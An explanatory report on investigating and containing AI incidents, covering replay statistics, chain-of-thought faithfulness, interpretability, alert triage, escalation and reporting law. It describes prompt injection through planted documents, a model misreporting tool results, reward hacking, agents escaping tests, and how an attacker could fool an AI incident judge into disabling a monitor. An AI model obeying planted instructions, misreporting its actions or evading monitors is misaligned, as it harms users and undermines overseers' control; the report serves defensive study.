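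The test can also miss a cause. If an attacker plants the same false promise in two FAQ entries and either is enough to mislead the chatbot, removing only one won't change its answer. An investigator who tests the entries one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

Other causes work only in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem together. If these were three separate changes, testing every combination would take eight versions of the model.

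### Replaying the case

In a controlled replay, an investigator restores the context, model version and settings from the trace and reruns the step many times to see how often the failure recurs. She then changes one factor, such as the planted sentence, and reruns the step the same number of times. Replacing the sentence with a harmless one of similar length is better than deleting the whole report, because models can react to small changes in their input.

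Tools should return recorded results during a replay, or the warehouse may ship another 400 units each time the replay reproduces the failure. If the agent makes a tool call that it didn't make in the original run, there is no recorded result to return, so someone has to make one up.

Rare failures make replay expensive. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

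1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 reruns give only a 9.5% chance of seeing it. An investigator needs about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance. A team that ended its investigation after 1,000 reruns with no failure would have learned very little.

Finding the cause of a failure takes more runs than reproducing it. In 30,000 runs, the failure would occur three times on average. Suppose it occurs three times with the planted sentence and never in another 30,000 runs without it. This suggests that the sentence contributed, but if it made no difference, all three failures would still occur in the runs with the sentence one time in eight. A split of five to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but to expect five failures, we would need about 50,000 runs with the sentence and another 50,000 without it.

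The investigator can often avoid most of this work by starting the replay later. Suppose the agent opens report 88 in one run in 1,000, and then obeys it one time in ten. The failure occurs in one in 10,000 runs from the start of the task, but in one in ten runs that start just after the agent has opened the report. With the later start, 29 reruns are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but the investigator can't learn from them why the agent opened the report.

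Replay also has trouble with single events. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ran experiments of this kind on medical diagnosis and other tasks. They removed one sentence from a prompt, such as the one giving the patient's sex, and estimated how often the model reached a given answer from 1,000 samples with the sentence and 1,000 without. Their measure of influence is one that epidemiologists call the excess fraction:

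(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of the outcome with the factor present and p₀ is the rate without it. If the planning agent ships goods in 10% of replays with the report and 4% without it, the report influenced at least 60% of the shipments made with it. Nobody can tell which ones, just as nobody can tell whether a particular smoker would have developed lung cancer anyway. If the agent never ships goods without the report, the report influenced every shipment made with it.

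These experiments used about 5,000 hours of computing on data centre chips, although the largest model had only 31 billion weights. An investigator with one incident and one suspect document needs far less, but searching through hundreds of possible factors could take a lot of computing.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text, before they answer or act. Reading it takes much less work than running a replay, and it may suggest a cause nobody had thought to test. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

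The best-known experiments use multiple-choice questions. A researcher asks a question, then repeats it with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint, including marks in the question's metadata and supposedly illicit information. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not evidence of faithfulness.

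Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so an investigator can't apply one model's figure to another. The rates also depend on how the answers are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that logs only what the customer saw discards most of this evidence.

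Models also give misleading reasons without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. Asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned about hemispheres and answered no. Asked the reverse, it often answered no again, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. By the paper's fairly strict criteria, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%. The last two figures are far better than those from the hint experiments, partly because this test catches only large and systematic contradictions.

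Some researchers think the case against chains of thought is overstated. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to models leaving out an influence without misstating the rest of their reasoning. That is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't help an investigator when the omitted influence is the planted instruction. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness when nobody knows the model's true reasoning, so all of these percentages are proxies.

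The hint test may also be going out of date. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post defending the test, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models did, which left fewer answers they influenced to examine.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) examines when a model's written reasoning is informative. The researchers tested seven models on four kinds of task to which they had added irrelevant details, with no instruction to act on the details or hide them. Another AI model then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the outcome.

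| Task | Example of an influence | Affected cases in which the monitor found it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | A passing remark about an airline's labour practices | 16% |
| Numerical ratings | A patient mentions that Mercury is in retrograde | 57% |
| Very hard exam questions | The worked examples all have the right answer in the same position | 5% for six models; 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
| Writing code | A colleague prefers a particular software library | 93% |

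The researchers told the monitor which detail to look for, which responders usually don't know. Ordinary instructions could also hide the evidence. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing, the monitor's success on everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the irrelevant details still changed the answers almost as often. A company that adds such an instruction after an incident might think it has fixed a bias when it has only made the bias harder to detect.

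Detection improved when a model had to work out the irrelevant detail by reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split a fact about an airline into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to connect them in writing. On everyday choices that could be rewritten this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models needed a chain of six links before they had to write out the connection, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15, so stronger models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

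Bürger and colleagues found that a factor can influence a model's reasoning without the model giving it as a reason. They studied cases from a difficult thyroid diagnosis task in which the model, Qwen3-8B, almost never reached the right answer without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and an entry about a thyroid drug at least 24%, yet the model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. The patient's sex had its effect mostly through the reasoning. When the researchers kept reasoning that the model had written without this information, and inserted it only where the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7% of its usual effect. The researchers expect a chain of thought to be informative about a factor when the model must devote several consecutive steps mainly to that factor. If they are right, a chain of thought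 is more useful for learning how an agent planned a ten-step shipment than for learning why it preferred one warehouse.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. Two of them are that the model needs the text for complex reasoning and that the text reflects the actual computation. The thyroid results suggest that the first can hold without the second.

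A chain of thought that mentions a planted instruction gives an investigator a good lead, which she can test with a replay, but the lack of a mention may be very weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a hint did or didn't influence an answer. If the model discloses real influences 25% of the time and never reports a false one, finding no mention of the hint lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 43%. With a disclosure rate of 93%, the probability would fall to about 7%. She therefore needs a disclosure rate for her own model on a similar task before she can treat a missing mention as evidence.

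### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. To build a probe that detects when a model has followed a planted instruction, they would collect activations from cases where it did and cases where it didn't. Training then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.

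Probes can detect information that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that probes could read the final answers of two large models from their activations well before a monitor could identify them from the chain of thought, especially on easy factual questions. On those questions, the models wrote some of their reasoning after they had in effect settled on an answer. On hard science questions, the reasoning appeared more genuine. However, a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

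Attribution graphs are meant to trace what the model used to produce its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they graphed the active features and how strongly each affected the others, then removed the minor connections. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin".

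A graph like this is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the substitute. The researchers tested it by altering activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and replacing "Texas" with "California" made it answer "Sacramento". This is a form of controlled replay in which the investigator changes a concept inside the model instead of a sentence in the prompt.

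The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Incident responders have to analyze the prompt that caused the incident, so they can't choose prompts that suit their tools, as researchers can.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using these tools on faults in a commercial model. An automated audit found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. When a result was inaccurate or surprising, the model typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected one. In many of its investigations of such behaviour, Anthropic used attribution graphs, features that showed which concepts were active, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in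 words.

Tools like these could distinguish between two explanations that look the same in a transcript. The model may have misread the tool's result, or it may have read the result correctly and written a different one. Better formatting of tool results might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

The card also shows that the oracle's descriptions can be partly wrong. Given the activations at the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the oracle correctly described a children's rhyme that was probably about to mention a rabbit. But it misquoted the line and guessed that the text came from the internet between about 2015 and 2020. An investigator should treat such a description as a lead to test.

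Most organisations can't use these methods themselves because they rent their models and have no access to the activations. The developer usually can, even if nobody recorded the activations at the time, because rerunning the saved context through the same version of the model reproduces them fairly closely.

### Three faults in the machinery

A model can also give bad answers for reasons unrelated to what it read or learned. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three faults in the systems that run its models.

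| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | New routing from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Rollbacks from 4 September |

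The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. These figures are compatible because one user can send many messages. Even at a constant 0.8%, somebody who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors clustered, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some users had a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

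Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, announced on 12 September that mitigations for all the faults were in place. According to the postmortem, however, the rollout of the routing fix was complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud only by 16 September, and was still under way on Amazon's.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. They were also too noisy. If a model scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions and a fault ruins its answers to 0.8% of them, its score would fall to about 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves such a score by more than a point. Anthropic also failed at first to connect a spike in complaints on 29 August with a routine load balancing change that day, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised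 to run them continuously on the live service.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. But they shouldn't have needed to read conversations to diagnose the first fault. Comparing the complaints with a record of which group of servers handled each request might have revealed it. Software could also count Thai characters in replies to English questions without showing the replies to an engineer.

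Explaining the model's reasons would not have revealed these faults. In the third, the model computed its probabilities, and the software that selects words then discarded the most likely word. The same faulty software would have selected the words in a chain of thought, which would not have identified the server or the compiler. The institute's phrase "basis for decision-making" fits this case poorly, but "internal state" fits better if it includes the settings of the servers and the word-selection software. An evaluator who tests observability only by asking staff to explain a model's reasons would miss this kind of failure.

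Replay could reveal such faults, but only on the type of chip where they occur. The faulty selection code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but on Google's AI chips its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

### Whether responders need reasons

Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. That supports the view that responders need to know only which input or component to remove, as with Company I's poisoned FAQ entry.

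The history of the same fault shows the risk of stopping there. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, exposing a deeper fault it had hidden. Understanding the cause better would have helped, but the cause was in a compiler and had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

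Sometimes the component that responders need to remove is already gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward signal that scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them.

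OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool as a stopgap. Removing the reward signal would have prevented the fault if OpenAI had done it earlier, but it could not repair a model that had already learned the habit. OpenAI found the cause by comparing usage figures and reward scores, without having to establish the model's reasoning.

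An agent's reasons matter more for predicting what it will do next than for containing the damage. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database after being asked to remove duplicates. Revoking its access contains the damage whatever the explanation. If the agent misunderstood "duplicate", the company may only need to give it a clearer instruction before restarting it. If it deleted the records because an empty database passes a test for duplicates, it may take similar shortcuts in jobs that don't involve databases, and the company should review its other permissions before restarting it. If the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, the company may have to restart the agent with fewer permissions and see how it handles similar jobs.

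## Deciding when a signal calls for a response

Before a company can investigate or restrict an agent, someone has to notice a sign that something may be wrong and decide that it is worth acting on. AI systems produce many such signs, and most turn out to be false alarms.

### Where signals come from

| Signal | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| System alerts on logins, traffic and errors | Break-ins, crashes, unusual load | Harm by an agent with valid permissions |
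| Output monitors, which check answers and actions | Leaked card numbers, banned content, orders over a limit | Plausible errors; harm that shows only across many outputs |
| Reasoning monitors, which read the chain of thought | Plans that the model writes out | Influences that the model doesn't mention |
| Accuracy measurements | Gradual decline | Rare failures; recent ones, if correct answers arrive late |
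| Users | Wrong or useless answers | Harm to other people; harm they enjoy, such as flattery |
| Outside researchers, partners and journalists | Harm beyond the company's own systems | Anything with no visible effect outside |

The first two rows may be of little help in a case like that of Company I's call centre chatbot, which promised free returns. No login had failed and no server was overloaded, and "returns are free" is a normal thing for a shop to say. In the AI Safety Institute's account, the public was the first to notice.

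TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a prediction by the Gartner analyst Craig Porter that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal policy violations, such as oversharing information, and misguided AI behaviour rather than attacks, but it gives no data to support the forecast. Porter's more useful point is that security operations centres cannot observe many AI risks, so the people who own the model or the business process have to provide the signal.

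Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later, so its figures for this week's fraud detection will be incomplete until next month.

Some incidents are visible only from outside the company. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. In the first, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the second, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence published disinformation for AI companies to pick up as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated its narratives 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered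 the wider Russian campaign, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers could have found it even by pooling all their data. A company therefore needs a way for outsiders to report problems and somebody to read the reports.

### Rare incidents and false alerts

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are real incidents. A monitor catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless runs. That sounds like a good monitor, but it produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day. The share of alerts that are real is:

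true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the company needs about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts to find nine incidents. The analysts will probably start closing alerts without reading them properly. A more accurate monitor would help, but for half its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

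A second check on the flagged runs is usually easier. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts remain. Now 45% of the alerts are real, and one analyst can review them in three hours. But the company misses almost two incidents a day (about 700 a year) instead of one.

These figures assume that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. They may not be, because the first monitor's false alerts are the harmless runs that looked most suspicious, such as large orders placed at night, and the second may flag them for the same reason. A second check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless runs in testing might still flag 40% of these. The analyst would then get about 400 false alerts a day, and only about 2% of alerts would be real. The company should therefore test the second check on runs that the first has already flagged.

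Shared mistakes also matter when a company runs two monitors on everything and responds if either raises an alert, so that it misses fewer incidents. If each monitor misses 10% of incidents independently, both will miss the same incident only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same incidents, the company will still miss 10%, and the second monitor adds only false alerts.

It is hard to get independent judgments from two similar language models. Their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, or trained one on the other's output. The company will probably give both models similar instructions about what counts as suspicious, and an attacker's wording that deceives one may well deceive the other. Buying the second model from a different supplier may reduce the overlap, but both models still read the same trace, so if it leaves out the delivery address, neither can detect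 that the goods are going somewhere strange.

A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. For example, ordinary software could compare every shipment with the customer orders in the sales database. A planted command might cause a language model to classify a shipment as legitimate, but it can't add a matching order to the database unless the agent has write access.

How certain the team needs to be depends on what it will do next. A response is worth making if:

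probability that the alert is real × harm it would prevent > cost of the response

Suppose an unauthorised shipment would cost the company $100,000. An alert from the first monitor has a 0.9% chance of being real, so acting on it saves about $900 on average. That justifies a $20 delay while someone checks the order, but not closing the warehouse at a cost of $20,000. After both checks, the expected saving is about $45,000, so closing the warehouse would be worthwhile if nothing cheaper would work. A team that uses one threshold for every response will take cheap precautions too late or expensive ones too often.

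### Testing escalation criteria

The team must also decide whether an incident needs attention from anyone else. The rules for deciding this are called escalation criteria. Gomez and colleagues tested whether such rules catch the incidents they should. They focused on the highest level of escalation, where governments coordinate internationally, but several of the faults they found could also affect a company's own rules.

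They drew up eight criteria from AI regulation and from practice in public health, finance and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart. It asks:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. Does it require immediate escalation because a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, somebody took a model's weights, or the developer lost control?
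4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that responders should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containment need international coordination?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes: escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard.

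The researchers ran ten incidents through the flowchart to see at which step each would have triggered escalation and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

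In one of the cases the flowchart discards, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting. The case is discarded because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. That may be right for an international body, but a company's own criteria should cover warnings that nobody passed on.

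Gomez and colleagues used the cases to identify four weaknesses in existing rules, particularly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models.

Many rules apply only once harm is confirmed. The researchers read SB 53 as counting the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer can see that somebody has copied the weights but not what happens to them afterwards. A hospital or police force may see the harm without knowing that a stolen model contributed. Public health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

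Rules that assess incidents one at a time miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people per hour. A single image might rate as moderately severe, but researchers put the whole pattern in the top two of five severity levels. The EU's resilience rules for finance, known as DORA, already require banks to add together computer incidents with the same root cause.

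Some thresholds are hard to test, and others are very high. The AI Act covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't easily translate that into something to check for in its logs. One of SB 53's tests requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which leaves out many serious incidents. DORA's thresholds are measurable and lower, such as a disruption that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

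Finally, the rules are designed for incidents with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that requires a response to any such harm would always be triggered, and one that requires a distinct event might never be triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. If 0.07% is normal, a random sample of a million users should include about 700 people with these risk factors, and that number would typically vary by only about 26 by chance. A week with 800 would warrant an investigation, even if nobody could tell which cases were new.

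This proposal is sensible, but it could make a bad situation look acceptable because the situation is stable. The researchers recognise that without agreed categories and common monitoring, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline, which is part of the problem.

The study is also less conclusive than its list of results suggests. The flowchart escalates the Grok images and the psychological harm for their severity. But the researchers say that neither case reached the required level in any category under the scale's quantified descriptions, and that the flowchart cannot combine scores across categories. Both results therefore depend heavily on judgement. The sample consists of ten notable cases, so it can reveal incidents that the criteria miss but provides little evidence of how many trivial ones they would escalate. When incidents are rare, these false alerts could be the larger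 problem.

### Duties to report to authorities

The law limits how long a company can spend deciding. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, which its governor signed that September.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Time limits | Status in late 2026 |
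|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days in general; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force since 2 August 2026 on one reading, but most high-risk rules start later |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the event | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
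| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

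Whether this duty binds anyone yet is unclear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation didn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the reporting duty has applied to some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the amended Act exempts most systems already on the market when the main rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could argue that it has no duty to report on a system that the law doesn't yet classify as high-risk. It would be safer to prepare as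 if the duty applied.

The position is clearer for the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that the July regulation left their dates alone. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice turns this into numbers. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

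- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day rule partly addresses Gomez and colleagues' complaint about waiting for harm, because it sets a separate deadline for stolen weights.

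Developers still have considerable discretion over what to report. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the EU AI Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

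The Commission may soon have to test these limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Act's research exemption might cover the tests, but people familiar with the matter said the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

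The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them, but the concern is reasonable, since finding a cause can take weeks. Reporting in stages largely resolves this concern. If an engineer first suspects on a Monday that somebody has copied a model's weights, the company can report the suspicion by Saturday and explain the cause in a later update. The company must therefore record both when staff first became suspicious and when they were sure.

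The Forum also warns that a reporting mandate does not replace the ability to respond. A company could meet a five-day reporting deadline while its agent kept causing harm for all five days.

### AI as an Incident Judge

People may be too slow even to read the alerts. The AI Safety Institute proposes handing much of the decision to "AI as an Incident Judge", a model that infers the cause of an incident and how far it has spread, then chooses the smallest containment measure that should work.

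When monitoring detects abnormal behaviour, the judge consults a record of the AI system's models, data, tools and past changes to work out which component is probably at fault and what depends on it. It then sends its decision to an "extended runtime", a layer of software around the AI system that keeps a list of permitted containment measures and carries them out. The judge might decide to switch to another model, for instance, or to stop one of an agent's functions. The results are added to the record so that the system can respond faster next time.

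The main advantage is speed. In the shipping trace, only 20 seconds passed between the search that returned the poisoned report and the warehouse's acceptance of the order. Nobody on call could have read the alert, found the report and blocked the shipment in that time. Porter warns that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions before a team investigates. A fixed rule can act just as fast, but only on a problem that somebody foresaw. A model might connect an unusual FAQ edit with a change in the chatbot's answers even if nobody had written a rule about either. Hugging Face used models to help analysts with triage in the July 2026 incident, which is a smaller role than deciding for them.

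A judge can make mistakes even without an attacker. Establishing that one document caused an agent's action may take dozens of reruns, while the judge would have to infer the cause from a single run in seconds. False alerts would also lead it to interfere with healthy runs. In the example of the million daily runs, it would interfere with about ten healthy runs a day if it acted on every alert that survived both checks, and about 1,000 if it acted on every alert from the first monitor.

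The judge may also have the same fault it is meant to detect. If the same model runs both the chatbot and the judge, and treats a planted sentence about returns as company policy, the judge may not flag the chatbot's answers. The institute warns that weaknesses can spread as companies distribute AI models, but it says this to argue for an early-warning network between organisations and doesn't apply it to the judge.

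Manipulation of the judge is probably the more serious danger. The judge has to read the report that misled the planning agent to find out why the agent shipped the goods. The attacker could add a second message to that report, telling any software that investigates it that the shipment is an approved drill and the stock monitor is faulty. A judge that believed the first claim would let the goods go, and one that believed the second might switch off a working monitor. The attacker would then influence the containment controls, which the institute wants to have higher privileges than the agent. Learning from past incidents could make this worse, because a false conclusion in the record would guide later decisions.

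The institute provides some protection by giving the judge a list of containment measures and asking for separate privileged access and auditable logs. It also asks for a procedure to correct false positives in the early-warning network, but proposes none for the judge's own decisions. In one scenario, the system finds mislabelled training data, corrects the model and returns it to service before any person intervenes. If the diagnosis were wrong, the company would be running an altered model that nobody had checked.

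A safer arrangement would let the judge take only brief and reversible steps by itself, such as holding a shipment for 15 minutes, and require a person to approve anything longer. Ordinary software can oversee the judge without another language model, by rejecting any action that isn't on the permitted list and calling a person if the judge disables several components within an hour. Staff should also review a sample of the alerts the judge dismissed, because when it wrongly ignores an incident, there is no intervention for anyone to question.

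## Containing part of a system without stopping all of it

A 15-minute hold on a shipment gives staff a little time to decide what else to contain. Stopping the whole AI system is usually the surest way to contain a problem, but it also stops the work that was going well. Nimura recommends "selective shutdown", in which staff isolate only the affected components and people take over the work. This only works if staff can switch off parts of the system separately, and it is risky if nobody knows which part is at fault.

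### Containment units

A containment unit is the smallest part of a system that staff can stop or isolate separately. For a RAG system, the AI Safety Institute suggests controlling search conditions, data sources and outside services one at a time. For an agent, it suggests controlling calls to outside services, individual modules and writes to memory in the same way. The table lists other units common in these systems, with suggested actions for each.

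| Unit | Action | What keeps working | What the action may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RAG system** | | | |
| Document | Disconnect it, so that searches no longer return it | Answers from all other documents | Copies, and other documents that quote it |
| Index (the searchable version of the documents) | Make it read-only, or switch to an earlier version | Searches, without the latest changes | Anything planted earlier |
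| Search service | Disconnect it, or switch to another | Answers from the company's own documents | Answers that the model invents to fill the gap |
| Model | Switch version, or stop it | The whole service, after a switch | A fault in the documents |
| **Agent** | | | |
| Tool | Disconnect it, or require human approval for each call | Tasks that don't need the tool | Another tool that does the same thing |
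| Permission | Make access read-only, or lower the limits | Reading, planning, small orders | The same permission held by another agent |
| Memory | Make it read-only, or disconnect it | Tasks that need no history | If read-only, instructions already in it |
| Sub-agent | Stop it | The other agents | A replacement that the parent agent starts |
| Model version | Switch to another | All functions, perhaps less well | A fault that both versions share |

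Two actions on the same unit can have different effects. In the shipping trace, the planning agent saved the note "Clear warehouse B before 03:00" in its memory. Making the memory read-only would stop the agent from saving more notes, but it could still read this one and act on it. Disconnecting the memory would prevent that and keep the note intact for investigators.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists similar measures for each type of system, at least one of which needs to be used with care. For a basic language model, it suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. This makes the output more predictable, which helps if harmful answers are rare. But if the model already gives the harmful answer most of the time, a lower temperature could make it give that answer every time.

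NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (Megas et al., 2025) treats the usual containment methods as sufficient, but its entry on response plans also calls for AI-specific procedures, including cutting a model's access to data, tools or networks. That entry gives some support to the institute's idea of localised control.

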